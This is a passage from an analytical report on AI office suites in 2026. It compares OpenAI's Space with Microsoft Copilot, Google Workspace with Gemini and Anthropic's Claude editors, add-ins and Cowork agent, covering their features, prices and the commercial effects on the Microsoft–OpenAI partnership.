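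### What Microsoft gains and loses when a customer moves

Suppose the 20-person agency now pays for Microsoft 365 with Copilot, at the list prices given earlier, and then buys ChatGPT Business for everyone at $4,800 a year. How Microsoft fares depends mostly on what the agency cancels. The table below uses these assumptions:

- OpenAI pays Microsoft 20% of the subscription. This is the reported rate, not a published one.
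- The cap has no effect.
- Microsoft's 25% stake is worth a quarter of the revenue that OpenAI keeps. This is generous, because OpenAI is still losing money.
- OpenAI's spending on Azure doesn't change.

| What the agency does | Payments to Microsoft | Revenue share | Value through the stake | Total for Microsoft, per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds ChatGPT and cancels nothing | No change | +$960 | +$960 | +$1,920 |
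| Replaces Copilot but keeps Microsoft 365 | −$2,280 | +$960 | +$960 | −$360 |
| Cancels Microsoft 365 and Copilot | −$5,640 | +$960 | +$960 | −$3,720 |

Microsoft gains only in the first row. In the second it loses slightly, but it would break even if OpenAI spent just 7.5% of the agency's subscription on Azure. In the third row OpenAI would have to spend 77.5%, which is hard to imagine for an ordinary subscription.

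The table shows revenue, but Microsoft makes more profit on each dollar of revenue from Office than from Azure. In the year to June, the part of Microsoft that includes Office kept about 60 cents of each dollar as operating profit, compared with about 41 cents for the part that includes Azure.

The revenue share ends after 2030. In this example, Microsoft's only gain from the subscription would then be $1,200 a year through its stake, and the three totals would become a gain of $1,200, a loss of $1,080 and a loss of $4,440. The same figures would apply earlier if OpenAI was going to reach the cap anyway.

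But these totals assume that the agency would otherwise have stayed with Office. If it was already planning to leave for Google's programs, Microsoft would lose the full $5,640 and have no share in the replacement. Losing the agency to OpenAI instead would cost Microsoft about a third less.

Microsoft 365 and the Office products reported with it brought in $111 billion in the year to June, a figure that includes some security and Windows products. A 1% fall would cost Microsoft about $1.1 billion. For the revenue share alone to make up that loss, OpenAI would need to sell an extra $5.6 billion in subscriptions. So Microsoft has reasons to want OpenAI to do well, but a much stronger reason to keep its Office customers.

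### A rivalry older than Pages

In its annual report for the year to June 2024, more than two years before Space, Microsoft named OpenAI as a competitor in AI products and search advertising, but not for Office. The 2026 report no longer names individual companies, but its reference to AI-first application companies fits OpenAI well.

Both companies have since reduced their dependence on each other. OpenAI agreed in the summer of 2025 to run some of its services on Google's cloud. Under the February deal with Amazon, OpenAI planned to use two gigawatts' worth of Amazon's AI chips, and Amazon planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI.

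Since October 2025, Microsoft has been free to pursue AGI alone or with other partners. By April 2026 it was using its own image model in PowerPoint and working to put its own speech-to-text model in Copilot and Teams. These are narrow tasks, but the small model for Excel that Nadella described in July does work that Copilot might otherwise send to OpenAI. Microsoft has also invested in Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, and in July Microsoft (2026) reported a $3.2 billion gain on that investment.

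Microsoft's shares fell by only about 3% on news of the April amendment, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft drops its exclusive licence to OpenAI’s technology*. Microsoft had lost its exclusive licence but no longer had to pay OpenAI a share of its revenue.

### Has the launch strained the partnership?

Neither company seems to have publicly discussed what Pages and Slides mean for their agreement. Nadella's praise for Astra on the October earnings call was about OpenAI's models, not its office tools. Millward reported that Nadella also said the number of Copilot customers paying by usage had grown by more than 75% in three months, but Nadella did not present this as a reply to OpenAI.

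OpenAI's executives have been just as quiet. Denise Dresser, its chief revenue officer, wrote in April that Microsoft would remain OpenAI's "primary cloud partner" while OpenAI's products became available on all clouds (W.Media's *Microsoft and OpenAI revise partnership terms on cloud access* quotes the post). Analysts do not seem to have published anything on how the launch affects the partnership, so the idea that it has caused a quarrel comes mainly from news coverage.

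Polite comments on an earnings call are weak evidence that the two companies are on good terms. Microsoft is unlikely to criticise, in front of investors, a company that provides a tenth of its revenue, and the two could be arguing in private. The comments also came early, when Slides had been out for less than two weeks and Plus subscribers did not have Space.

Still, the public terms fit better with the partnership already allowing OpenAI to compete in office software. In both rounds of negotiation, the companies gave each other more freedom. Microsoft can build rival models, and OpenAI can use rival clouds. By the second round, in April 2026, Microsoft had known for at least ten months, from The Information's report, that OpenAI was designing office tools. That round was a good opportunity for Microsoft to seek a ban on those tools if it considered one essential, but the companies announced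 no such ban.

The strain is more likely to be commercial than legal. Microsoft can give more of Copilot's work to its own models, and OpenAI can send more of its computing to Amazon and Google once it has met its commitment to Azure. Both companies were moving in that direction before September, so it would be hard to show that Pages caused any particular decision.

A serious dispute would probably require customers to start cancelling Microsoft 365, not just adding ChatGPT to it, and Microsoft's income from OpenAI to stop growing. Neither has happened yet. That income could stop growing without any quarrel when the revenue share runs out at the end of 2030. Microsoft would then have two years left on its licence, and the companies would have to negotiate a new one as more direct competitors than they are now.

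## Google Workspace with Gemini

Reviewers who described how people use Space mostly compared it with Google's programs before Microsoft's, because Space and Google's programs both let people edit together in a browser and keep their files in a shared drive. Word offers joint editing too, but it began as a program for one person's computer, and many people still email Word files to each other. At the time of the 2025 leak, Tom's Guide was already looking forward to no longer switching between Google Docs, Slack and ChatGPT.

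Google Workspace also has things that Space lacks, including a shared spreadsheet editor, email and a calendar.

### What Gemini does in Google's programs

Gemini appears in a panel beside the file in Docs, Sheets and Google Slides. In March 2026 it began drafting documents, spreadsheets and presentations from a user's emails, chats and files, according to eWeek's *Google Expands Gemini AI Across Docs, Sheets, Slides, and Drive* (2026). These features were in beta for paying individuals and for businesses in a test programme. VentureBeat's *Google upgrades Gemini for Workspace* reports that the new Drive features were at first available only to customers in the United States.

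Gemini can now work across several files and programs. Until September, a user had to be in Docs to get a personalised document and in Sheets to get a spreadsheet. Google's *Create content, schedule events, and coordinate tasks across Workspace* (2026) explains that someone reading email can ask for either. Gemini creates the file in the background and saves it to Drive. Google's sample prompts include a request for a presentation on customers that draws on a project's spreadsheets, reports and emails.

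Gemini finds the right material using Workspace Intelligence, a system that tracks how a user's files, projects and colleagues relate to one another. It does roughly what Work IQ does for Copilot.

| Feature | What it does | When |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting from a user's own material | Uses emails, chats and files for a first draft | Beta in March 2026 |
| Files from a Gemini chat | Turns a conversation into a Google file or a PDF | Late April |
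| Docs Live | Turns speech into a structured document | Announced 19 May; release began in early September |
| Tasks across programs | Creates a document, spreadsheet or presentation from another program | 9 September |
| Outside services | Lets Gemini use Asana, Salesforce, HubSpot and others | 15 September |
| Sheets canvas | Builds interactive dashboards and boards from a spreadsheet | Announced 22 April; on Google's list for September |
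| Custom skills | Saves instructions that a team can reuse | Announced 22 April; release reported on 10 November |

As the table shows, Google often announces a feature months before most customers get it. *10 more announcements from Google Workspace at Cloud Next ‘26* (Kim, 2026) presented Sheets canvas and skills in April. HelenTech's *Google、2026 年 9 月の Workspace Drop を発表* (2026) listed Sheets canvas among the September updates, and GadgetBond's *Google Workspace gets custom AI skills across its apps* (2026) reported the release of skills in November. Docs Live took more than three months to go from its announcement in *New ways to create and get things done in Google Workspace* (Kim, 2026) to the release described in *Google rolling out Gmail Live, Docs Live, and Keep Live* (Li, 2026). Suitebriar's *Google Workspace Updates Weekly Recap April 27th* includes file creation in the Gemini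 app.

Sheets canvas resembles the interactive elements in Pages but works on live spreadsheet data. Skills are closer to ChatGPT's templates, although they can cover a whole procedure. In Kim's example, a skill compares each new invoice with earlier ones in the inbox and points out discrepancies.

### Can a Google document update itself?

Most of these features run only when a user asks for something. For recurring work, Google has Workspace Studio, where people describe an automation in plain language and Gemini builds it. The Next Web's *Google just launched its agentic enterprise play* gives the example of a reminder every Friday to update a tracker, though a person still has to make the update.

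An automation can also start when a meeting's outputs, such as its notes, are ready. In spring 2026, Google raised the number of meetings that can trigger one automation from one to 100. In September, it said automations would "soon" be able to create documents and presentations too. A team could then get a new report after every meeting.

OpenAI's "Keep updated" differs slightly from this because it changes an existing page. Google has announced no equally simple setting for Docs. Someone with technical skills could probably build one using custom scripts in Workspace Studio, but most project managers would not want to.

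### Do OpenAI's agents have a different role?

Keverenge reported OpenAI's claim that its agents are different because they work in the shared workspace and do not just assist from the side. At launch, "from the side" was a fair and almost literal description of Gemini for most of Google's customers. Google's September examples for Docs, Gmail and Google Slides all tell the user to open the side panel. The user asks, Gemini produces something, and the user checks it. In Pages, anyone with a Dot can give it a job in a comment, where the team also discusses the text.

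Google would dispute the description. In April, Kim said the company was no longer content with an assistant that waits for a prompt, according to SiliconANGLE's *With Workspace Intelligence, Google’s productivity suite gets more AI smarts* (2026). On the same day, Google announced something much closer to Space, but in Gemini Enterprise, a separate product that companies use to build and run agents.

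Gholami (2026), in *Gemini Enterprise for the agentic task force*, described Projects, a shared workspace for people and agents. Its editor, Canvas, lets a team write documents and presentations together. Projects and Canvas are unrelated to the ChatGPT features of the same names. Agents can run for hours or days, and an inbox shows which of them need a person's input. Google announced the idea five months before OpenAI did. But it planned to release the features over the following months, and Kim wrote that editing Docs and Google Slides files in Canvas would start as a private preview, so the announcement is poor evidence that many teams were working this way by September.

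On 8 October, nine days after OpenAI's conference, Kurian (2026), who runs Google Cloud, which sells to businesses, introduced the Gemini agent in *Gemini at Work 2026*. The agent works in Workspace, Gemini Enterprise and other companies' services. *Google Cloud announces 'Gemini agent' as 'universal agent for work'* (Li, 2026) quotes Google's advice to give it "objectives, not instructions", and *Google launches Gemini AI workplace agent that can write code* (CBS News, 2026) reports that it can also write and run code.

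*Google reveals Gemini Agents* (Hale, 2026) reported that Google's agents will get their own Gmail accounts. If these accounts can also open files in Drive, colleagues could share a document with an agent as they would with a new employee. The agent's role would then be hard to distinguish from a Dot's.

These agents currently differ mainly in who can use them. Sood (2026) notes in *Google just gave Gemini a new role to fill at work* that the Gemini agent is in private preview for enterprise customers only. Since 2 December, adults on Plus in supported regions have been able to get a Dot for $20 a month. Google's nearest equivalent for individuals is Gemini Spark, an always-on agent announced in May. Spark connects to Workspace, but people use it in the Gemini app, not as a participant in a document.

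OpenAI's claim therefore holds against the Gemini side panel and largely against Spark, but not against Projects or the Gemini agent. It will mean less if Google releases those two more widely.

### From meeting notes to a report and a deck

Suppose the project manager from the earlier examples has six weeks of meeting notes in a Drive folder and needs a report that four colleagues can correct, then a short deck for the company's leadership.

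In Google Workspace, the manager opens the folder and asks Gemini for the report, which Gemini saves in Drive as a Google document. The manager checks it against the notes and shares it. Once the team has finished, the manager opens the side panel in Docs and asks for a deck, naming an older presentation as a model for the style. According to *Less switching, more flow* (Daley, 2026), Gemini then picks out the main points, arranges them on editable slides and saves the presentation to Drive.

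With Space, the manager connects Google Drive to ChatGPT, then asks for a page based on the notes. The four colleagues edit the page and leave comments, some addressed to ChatGPT or a Dot. The manager then goes to Work and asks for a deck based on the report. The deck opens in Slides.

| Step | Google Workspace | ChatGPT with Space | Hand-over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the notes | Gemini reads the folder in Drive | ChatGPT reads it through a connection | Only with Space: from Google to OpenAI |
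| Write the report | A Google document | A page | Google: Drive to Docs. OpenAI: chat to page |
| Correct it together | In Docs | In Pages, if everyone has Space | None |
| Make the deck | From the side panel in Docs | From a request in Work | Google: Docs to Google Slides. OpenAI: page to chat, then chat to Slides |
| Present it | In Google Slides | In ChatGPT | None, unless the manager exports the deck |

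Google's version involves three programs but only one company and one set of accounts. The four colleagues can correct a Google document without an AI subscription. With Space, each of them needs a paid ChatGPT plan, and the contents of the notes go to a second company. If leadership wants the deck in Google Slides, the manager also has to export it and deal with any formatting changes.

Space is more convenient after the first draft. If someone corrects the notes a week later, neither the Google document nor the page updates by default, but the manager can tell ChatGPT to keep the page current. A colleague can also ask a Dot to find a missing figure while the manager does something else.

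The job-cuts problem from the section on permissions exists in both products. Google promises that Gemini cannot read a file its user cannot open, but this does not prevent the problem, because the manager in that example had access to the file. Gemini asks for confirmation before it sends an email or schedules a meeting, but Google does not mention a similar check for sharing a document that Gemini has written.

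The manager could also do the task without Gemini or Space by following OpenAI's walkthrough, described earlier, and having ChatGPT make both files in Google's formats. The colleagues could then comment in Docs without a ChatGPT account. This may be the most sensible way for a team that already works in Google's programs to try ChatGPT, although team members cannot use comments in Docs to assign work to a Dot, as they can with comments on a page.

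It is hard to say which product produces better reports because nobody seems to have published a comparison using the same notes. Daley writes that Gemini gets a presentation "nearly to the finish line" in one step, but Daley is a product manager for Google Workspace. Google's new features worked only in English at launch.

### Users, customers and prices

In April 2026, Google said that Workspace had over 3 billion users and more than 13 million customers. In May, it said that more than 4 billion people relied on Workspace apps such as Gmail, Docs and Drive. Google must have updated an old figure or counted differently, because it did not gain a billion users in four weeks.

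Both figures include people with free accounts, many of whom may use only Gmail. The 13 million customers range from self-employed people to some of the largest American companies, so one customer can have one seat or 100,000. Neither number is comparable with Microsoft's 450 million paid commercial seats.

Google includes Gemini in its business plans. In January 2025 it stopped selling the assistant to businesses as a separate add-on and raised the price of Business Standard from $12 to $14 per person a month, with a one-year commitment. After the change, Business Starter cost $7 and Business Plus $22. Google may have changed these US prices since.

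At $14 per user, the 20-person design agency would pay $280 a month for Google Workspace with Gemini. Microsoft 365 without the full version of Copilot costs the same, and Microsoft's bundle with it costs $190 more. Adding ChatGPT Business to either Workspace or Microsoft 365 without full Copilot would bring the bill to $680.

Google lists Business Standard and Business Plus, but not Starter, the cheapest plan, for the cross-program tasks it released in September. Individuals need Google AI Pro or Ultra. Heavy use may also cost more. AI Directory's *Google embeds Gemini inside Google Workspace apps* reports that Google changed how it sells advanced AI features on 1 March 2026, and Google's September announcement mentions usage limits and an add-on called AI Expanded Access.

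On 10 November, Google (2026) began giving all adult Workspace users email summaries and basic writing help in Gmail, which personal accounts and some Workspace plans already had. People who get these features at no extra cost may see less reason to pay for a second assistant, though neither feature replaces a shared page.

Google is also trying to win over Office customers. In April it announced a faster way to move a company's emails and files from Microsoft 365, a converter for Office macros (small programs inside Office files), and redlining in Docs, which marks changes to a text. An agency that wants to leave Word but still receives contracts with tracked changes would probably find Google's suite a safer replacement than Pages.

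### How ChatGPT uses Google Drive

A customer can use both Google Workspace and ChatGPT, because ChatGPT can read files in Google Drive as a connected app. The agency could keep its email, budget and finished documents with Google and use Space only for drafts. When a user connects the relevant Google app, ChatGPT can also create and edit files in Google's formats, though OpenAI warns that the available actions depend on the file type, the plan and the organisation's settings. Since 7 August, text pasted from Google Docs into ChatGPT on the web has kept its headings and bold type, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business catatan rilis*, the Indonesian version of its release notes.

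In *Simplifying agent access while keeping organizations in control* (2026), published on 24 November, Google announced the general release of tools that let outside agents work with Drive, Docs, Sheets, Google Slides and Gmail. The tools use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI systems to other software. An agent that uses them does not have to click through a browser, which caused the slow editing that Shipper noticed in Google Docs. OpenAI has not said whether ChatGPT will use them.

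Gemini depends on other companies in the same way. Since 15 September, it has been able to connect to services such as Salesforce and QuickBooks from inside Workspace (Google, 2026).

OpenAI probably needs Google here more than Google needs OpenAI. Space is much less useful to the agency if ChatGPT cannot read its files, and Google sets the usage limits and terms for outside agents. Google's customers can also block access. Kim wrote that companies can encrypt their most sensitive files so that neither agents nor Google can read them. But Google has a good reason to keep the connection open, since customers who keep their files in Drive also keep paying for Workspace.

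### Google's response to Space

Google does not seem to have commented publicly on Space. It had announced Projects and long-running agents in April and Spark in May, so it was very likely planning the Gemini agent before OpenAI's conference, even though the agent came soon enough after Space to look like a reply.

Google's later decisions about free features could owe more to competition. On 17 November, Woodward (2026) announced in *Put Gemini to work for you* that Tasks in Gemini, which does jobs on a user's behalf, was now free in six countries and worked more closely with Workspace. Three days later, OpenAI began opening Space to Plus subscribers. Google did not mention OpenAI when explaining the change, and it had its own reasons to get more people using Gemini.

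## Anthropic's office tools

Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI assistant Claude, released a shared document editor and a presentation editor on 16 September 2026, thirteen days before OpenAI announced Pages. A spreadsheet editor followed in November. Anthropic now has all three programs in the definition of an office suite given at the start, and OpenAI has two, although Anthropic's spreadsheet editor is still in beta.

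In *Anthropic merges its chat and agentic products into one AI assistant*, a Fortune article on the September launch, Nolan (2026) treated the editors as part of an "everything app", a single program for searching, writing, coding and managing files. Nolan did not call the launch an attack on Office, but noted that OpenAI was pursuing the same "everything app" idea.

### From downloadable files to shared editors

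Anthropic's first office feature, introduced in September 2025, lets users describe a document, attach data and download a finished Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF file. Claude writes and runs code to build the file, so a spreadsheet can contain working formulas. The feature began on paid plans, but Anthropic's *Create and edit files with Claude* now lists it for all users, including those on the Free plan.

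| Date | What Anthropic released | Who got it |
|---|---|---|
| 9 September 2025 | Creation of office files in chat | Paid plans; later everyone |
| January 2026 | Cowork, an agent for files and desktop tasks | Max, then Pro within days |
| 11 March 2026 | Excel and PowerPoint add-ins that share one conversation | Paid plans |
| 10 April 2026 | Word add-in, as a beta | Team and Enterprise; later all paid plans |
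| 16 September 2026 | Claude Docs and Claude Slides, as betas | Paid plans; everyone since 8 October |
| 6 October 2026 | Add-on for Google Docs, Sheets and Google Slides, as a beta | Paid plans |
| 10 November 2026 | Claude Sheets and Claude Whiteboards, as betas | Paid plans |

Two days after the last of these releases, Anthropic began testing a feature that joins video calls, takes notes and builds documents while people talk (Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Meetings, now in beta* (2026)). The feature resembles OpenAI's Meetings plugin.

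### Claude Docs, Claude Slides and Claude Sheets

Claude Docs works much like Pages. Several people can type in a document at once, and anyone can ask for a change in the chat or mention @Claude in a comment on a passage. A document can have several tabs.

A chart in Claude Docs keeps its old figures until someone asks Claude for the latest ones, according to Digital Matters' *What Are Claude Docs and Slides?* (2026). OpenAI's "Keep updated" setting, by contrast, can rewrite a page when something changes in Slack. Anthropic has a separate dashboard tool, Claude Data, for figures that refresh automatically. Pages is therefore better suited to a weekly report with a written summary, unless the team would rather have a person start every update.

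Anthropic describes its export options in more detail than OpenAI does. Anthropic's *What are artifacts and how do I use them?* lists Word, PDF, Markdown (plain text with simple formatting marks) and Google Docs as formats for documents. Users can export presentations as PowerPoint or PDF files, or send them directly to Google Slides as editable files. As with OpenAI's Slides, a company should still check its own template and charts before relying on the result.

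Claude Docs had no version history when Digital Matters described it, and the article advised readers to use the new editors for drafting and export a file before sending it for review. Some of its other warnings are out of date. The article, dated 20 October, describes both editors as betas for paying customers, but Anthropic had ended the beta and opened them to every plan on 8 October. It also says the editors do not work for organisations that manage their own encryption keys, but Anthropic says they now do.

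Claude Sheets is a spreadsheet tool, which OpenAI does not yet have, but it suits only simple work. It can build a campaign tracker or a hiring budget with tabs, formulas and drop-down lists. Colleagues can edit the cells together, and Claude outlines each edit it makes so they can follow the changes. In *Claude Whiteboards, Claude Sheets, and Claude Data* (2026), Anthropic admits that the functions are basic for now and directs anyone who needs more to Excel, either by exporting the file or by using its add-in. The project manager from the earlier examples could keep a list of costs in Claude Sheets, but a finance department with a linked forecast would stay in Excel.

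On 8 October, Anthropic's *Build live dashboards and animate explainers with Claude* (2026) reported that people had made more than 45 million documents, decks and designs in the 22 days since the launch, or about two million a day. OpenAI's release notes give no comparable number for Space. Anthropic's count does not separate documents from designs, and it includes files that people never reopened.

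### Sending a document to someone outside

The design agency that wanted three people at a client to comment on a proposal would find this slightly easier with Claude Docs than with Pages. Each of them needs a paid ChatGPT plan to read a page in Space. With Claude Docs, the agency can share a link that works for anyone signed in to Claude, even on a free account.

But according to Anthropic, people who open a document through such a link can only read it, so the client would still have to send comments by email. Most other things people make in Claude, probably including presentations, open from a link without an account.

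The agency should test sharing outside the organisation before promising a client a link. Digital Matters wrote that users on the Team and Enterprise plans could not share documents outside their organisation. The owner of either plan can also turn off outside sharing.

Claude's editors don't remove the risk in the job-cuts example either, although interactive tools made in Claude are somewhat safer. If a tool reads from a connected app such as Slack, each person who opens it has to connect their own account, so it should fetch only what that person is already allowed to see.

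### Claude inside Word, Excel and PowerPoint

A company that wants to keep its documents where they are can use Claude as an add-in. Anthropic's *Claude for Microsoft 365* lists add-ins for Word, Excel, PowerPoint and Outlook, all generally available on every paid plan. OpenAI's add-in also works on the Free and Go plans but does not cover Outlook. Anthropic charges for its add-ins but not for its document and presentation editors. OpenAI does nearly the opposite, charging for Space but offering a small amount of free add-in use.

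The Word add-in suits contracts particularly well. If the agency's client returns a contract full of tracked changes, Claude can summarise what the other side altered and point out the changes worth resisting. Its own edits appear as tracked changes, which a lawyer can accept or reject one at a time in Word as usual. It can also work through a list of comments, editing the passage each one refers to and replying with what it did. OpenAI's Pages doesn't offer a comparable record of changes, and neither does Claude Docs, as far as Anthropic's help pages show.

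In PowerPoint, Claude reads the slide master of the open file and builds new slides from its layouts, fonts and colours. OpenAI warns that its add-in may struggle with complex templates and custom fonts. Anthropic gives no such warning in its description of templates, but a company's account of its own product is weak evidence of a real difference.

The add-ins can also share information. If a budget is open in Excel and a deck in PowerPoint, Claude can use the conversation about one while editing the other, so the user does not have to explain the budget twice. This is on by default on Pro and Max plans, but an owner has to allow it on Team and Enterprise plans.

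In March 2026, early versions of the tools could work only with files that were already open and saved no chat history between sessions, and customers' audit logs did not record Claude's activity (Anthropic's *Work across Excel and PowerPoint*). Anthropic has since fixed at least part of the audit problem by letting Enterprise administrators send a record of prompts, actions and document references to their own monitoring system (Anthropic's *Collaborate with Claude across Excel, PowerPoint, Word and Outlook*).

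Google's customers got a similar add-on in October. By default, Claude shows each proposed change on a card and waits for approval. Users can also create or edit Google files from within Claude through a direct connection, according to Anthropic's *Claude now works with Google Docs, Sheets, and Slides* (2026). That connection weakens one argument for Pages, since it should avoid most of the delay that Shipper noticed in Google Docs.

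### Cowork

Cowork is Anthropic's agent for people who don't write software. It grew out of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, and applies the same method to ordinary files. The user gives it access to a folder and describes a result, and Cowork reads what it needs, works through the steps and saves the output. The project manager could give it six weeks of meeting notes and ask for a report, a cost table and a short deck. The Decoder's *Claude Cowork expands to all paid plans on macOS and Windows* reports that, according to Anthropic, people in marketing, finance and law use it for project reports, presentations and research.

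Anthropic released Cowork in January 2026, first to Max subscribers and then, within the same week, to Pro subscribers. In April it extended Cowork to all paid plans and added controls for companies, such as role-based access and per-team spending limits. The activity records include which files Cowork read or changed, and whether a person approved each action or it ran automatically. In the job-cuts example, these records could help the company find out whether the agent had opened the restricted file.

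In September Anthropic merged Cowork with ordinary chat, so users no longer choose between them before starting a task. The change reached individual subscribers first. On Team and Enterprise plans it applies only where the organisation has turned it on. By default, Claude asks before it acts, but users can let it keep working and check in less often.

The merger could make Claude more expensive to use, because an agent uses tokens to read files, plan and check its work. Nolan cites a Stanford study in which agents used about 1,000 times as many tokens as simple chat. The study looked at programming, where an agent may read thousands of lines of code, so a packing list or a two-page report should need far fewer tokens. Still, Anthropic's *Claude Cowork* warns that the agent uses up a plan's allowance faster than chat does. Pro costs $20 a month, the same as ChatGPT Plus, and people who give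 the agent work all day may need Max at $100 or Ultra at $200.

### How Anthropic's approach differs from OpenAI's

Until September 2026, Anthropic differed from OpenAI in having no shared editor, and it worked on files that belonged in other companies' programs. Now both companies offer a shared editor and tools for working on such files. In November, Anthropic promoted Space with an argument OpenAI had used. It said that moving work to another program had cut Claude off from later changes, and that a team's documents could now stay in Claude.

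| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Document editor | Claude Docs, on every plan | Pages, on Plus and above |
| Presentation editor | Claude Slides, on every plan | Slides, on Plus and above |
| Spreadsheet editor | Claude Sheets, a beta on paid plans | Promised |
| Add-in for Word, Excel and PowerPoint | Paid plans | Every plan |
| Text that updates itself | Not in Claude Docs; Claude Data keeps dashboards current | Pages and Slides |
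| Export of documents to Word | Yes | Undocumented |

The remaining difference is one of emphasis. Space is meant to hold a team's work, with shared folders, uploaded files and agents that return to a page without a new request. Claude's editors save everything to a tab called Artifacts, Anthropic's word for anything Claude makes that a person might show to someone else. Anthropic also regularly directs users to other companies' software, where they can continue a whiteboard in Miro, a spreadsheet in Airtable or Smartsheet, and a contract in Word.

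This makes Anthropic look less like a rival to Office than OpenAI does, even though Anthropic has more office programs. It also makes Claude easier to try. The agency could write a proposal in Claude Docs and export it to Word without deciding whether to move its files.

### Microsoft as Anthropic's customer and competitor

Microsoft began offering Claude models in Copilot in September 2025, at first for research tasks and building agents. By early 2026, people using Agent Mode in Excel, which carries out multi-step tasks, could choose between OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, according to The AI Report's *Anthropic's Claude Deepens Integration with Microsoft Excel, Now Available to Pro Users*. Both companies have since replaced those models.

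Microsoft's long-task agent is also called Cowork. In March, VentureBeat's *Anthropic gives Claude shared context across Microsoft Excel and PowerPoint* reported that Claude partly powers this agent and described Anthropic's improved add-ins as a possible challenge to it. An Excel user could therefore get help from Claude through a Copilot licence, or buy Claude from Anthropic and use it in an Excel sidebar.

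In the first case, Microsoft keeps the customer, sets the price and can switch to another model when a cheaper one is good enough, as it has begun to do with its own small model for common Excel tasks. In the second, Anthropic collects the subscription and Microsoft may lose a Copilot seat. Microsoft keeps the Word licence in both cases, since the add-in requires Word, and could lose it only to Claude's own editors.

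Microsoft can earn money even when a customer prefers Anthropic's add-in, because customers can run it through Microsoft Foundry, the part of Azure that sells access to AI models. Their employees then don't need Claude accounts. In a wider agreement in November 2025, Anthropic committed to buying $30 billion of computing from Azure, and Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic.

Microsoft supplies, part-owns and competes with OpenAI, and it now has much the same relationship with Anthropic on a smaller scale. That gives Microsoft some protection if either company becomes a serious threat to Office, because Copilot can rely more on the other.

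### Which company's models do better office work?

Claude Opus 4.1 scored higher than OpenAI's GPT-5 on GDPval, a test that OpenAI itself released in September 2025. The test used tasks from 44 occupations, and many of the tasks called for a document, spreadsheet or presentation. Professionals from each occupation compared a model's work with a person's, without knowing which was which. They judged Claude's work to be as good as the person's or better in just under half of the cases. Claude did especially well on appearance, such as formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5 did better on accuracy.

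The result is more credible because the company that ran the test sells the product that lost. But it is a poor guide to buying software in December 2026, since both models are long out of date. The graders also judged only finished files, so the test did not measure how well either company's editor handles several colleagues commenting on a shared document.

The split between appearance and accuracy still matters because a well-designed deck can make a wrong figure look more trustworthy. A team choosing between the two assistants could give both the notes for last month's report, whose facts it already knows, and first check whether anything, such as the two-week delay, is missing or wrong.

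### The fall in software shares in February 2026

Investors worried about Anthropic's agents well before the company had a document editor. At the end of January 2026, Anthropic released plugins that adapted Cowork to particular fields, including law. A few days later, shares in many software and information companies fell sharply. Thomson Reuters, which sells legal research, and LegalZoom, which sells legal documents and services online, each lost more than a tenth of their value in a day.

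Investors feared that if an agent could do the work, customers would have less reason to pay for specialised programs, or would need licences for fewer employees. A plugin released days earlier could not yet have taken much business from anyone, so the fall reflected expectations about later years.

So far, sales of Microsoft 365 don't support those expectations. About eight months after the fall, its revenue from organisations and its number of paid commercial seats were both still growing, although annual contracts could be hiding some losses. But customers who wanted to replace Office with agents had already had Cowork for most of that year, and Microsoft's figures show no sign that many did.
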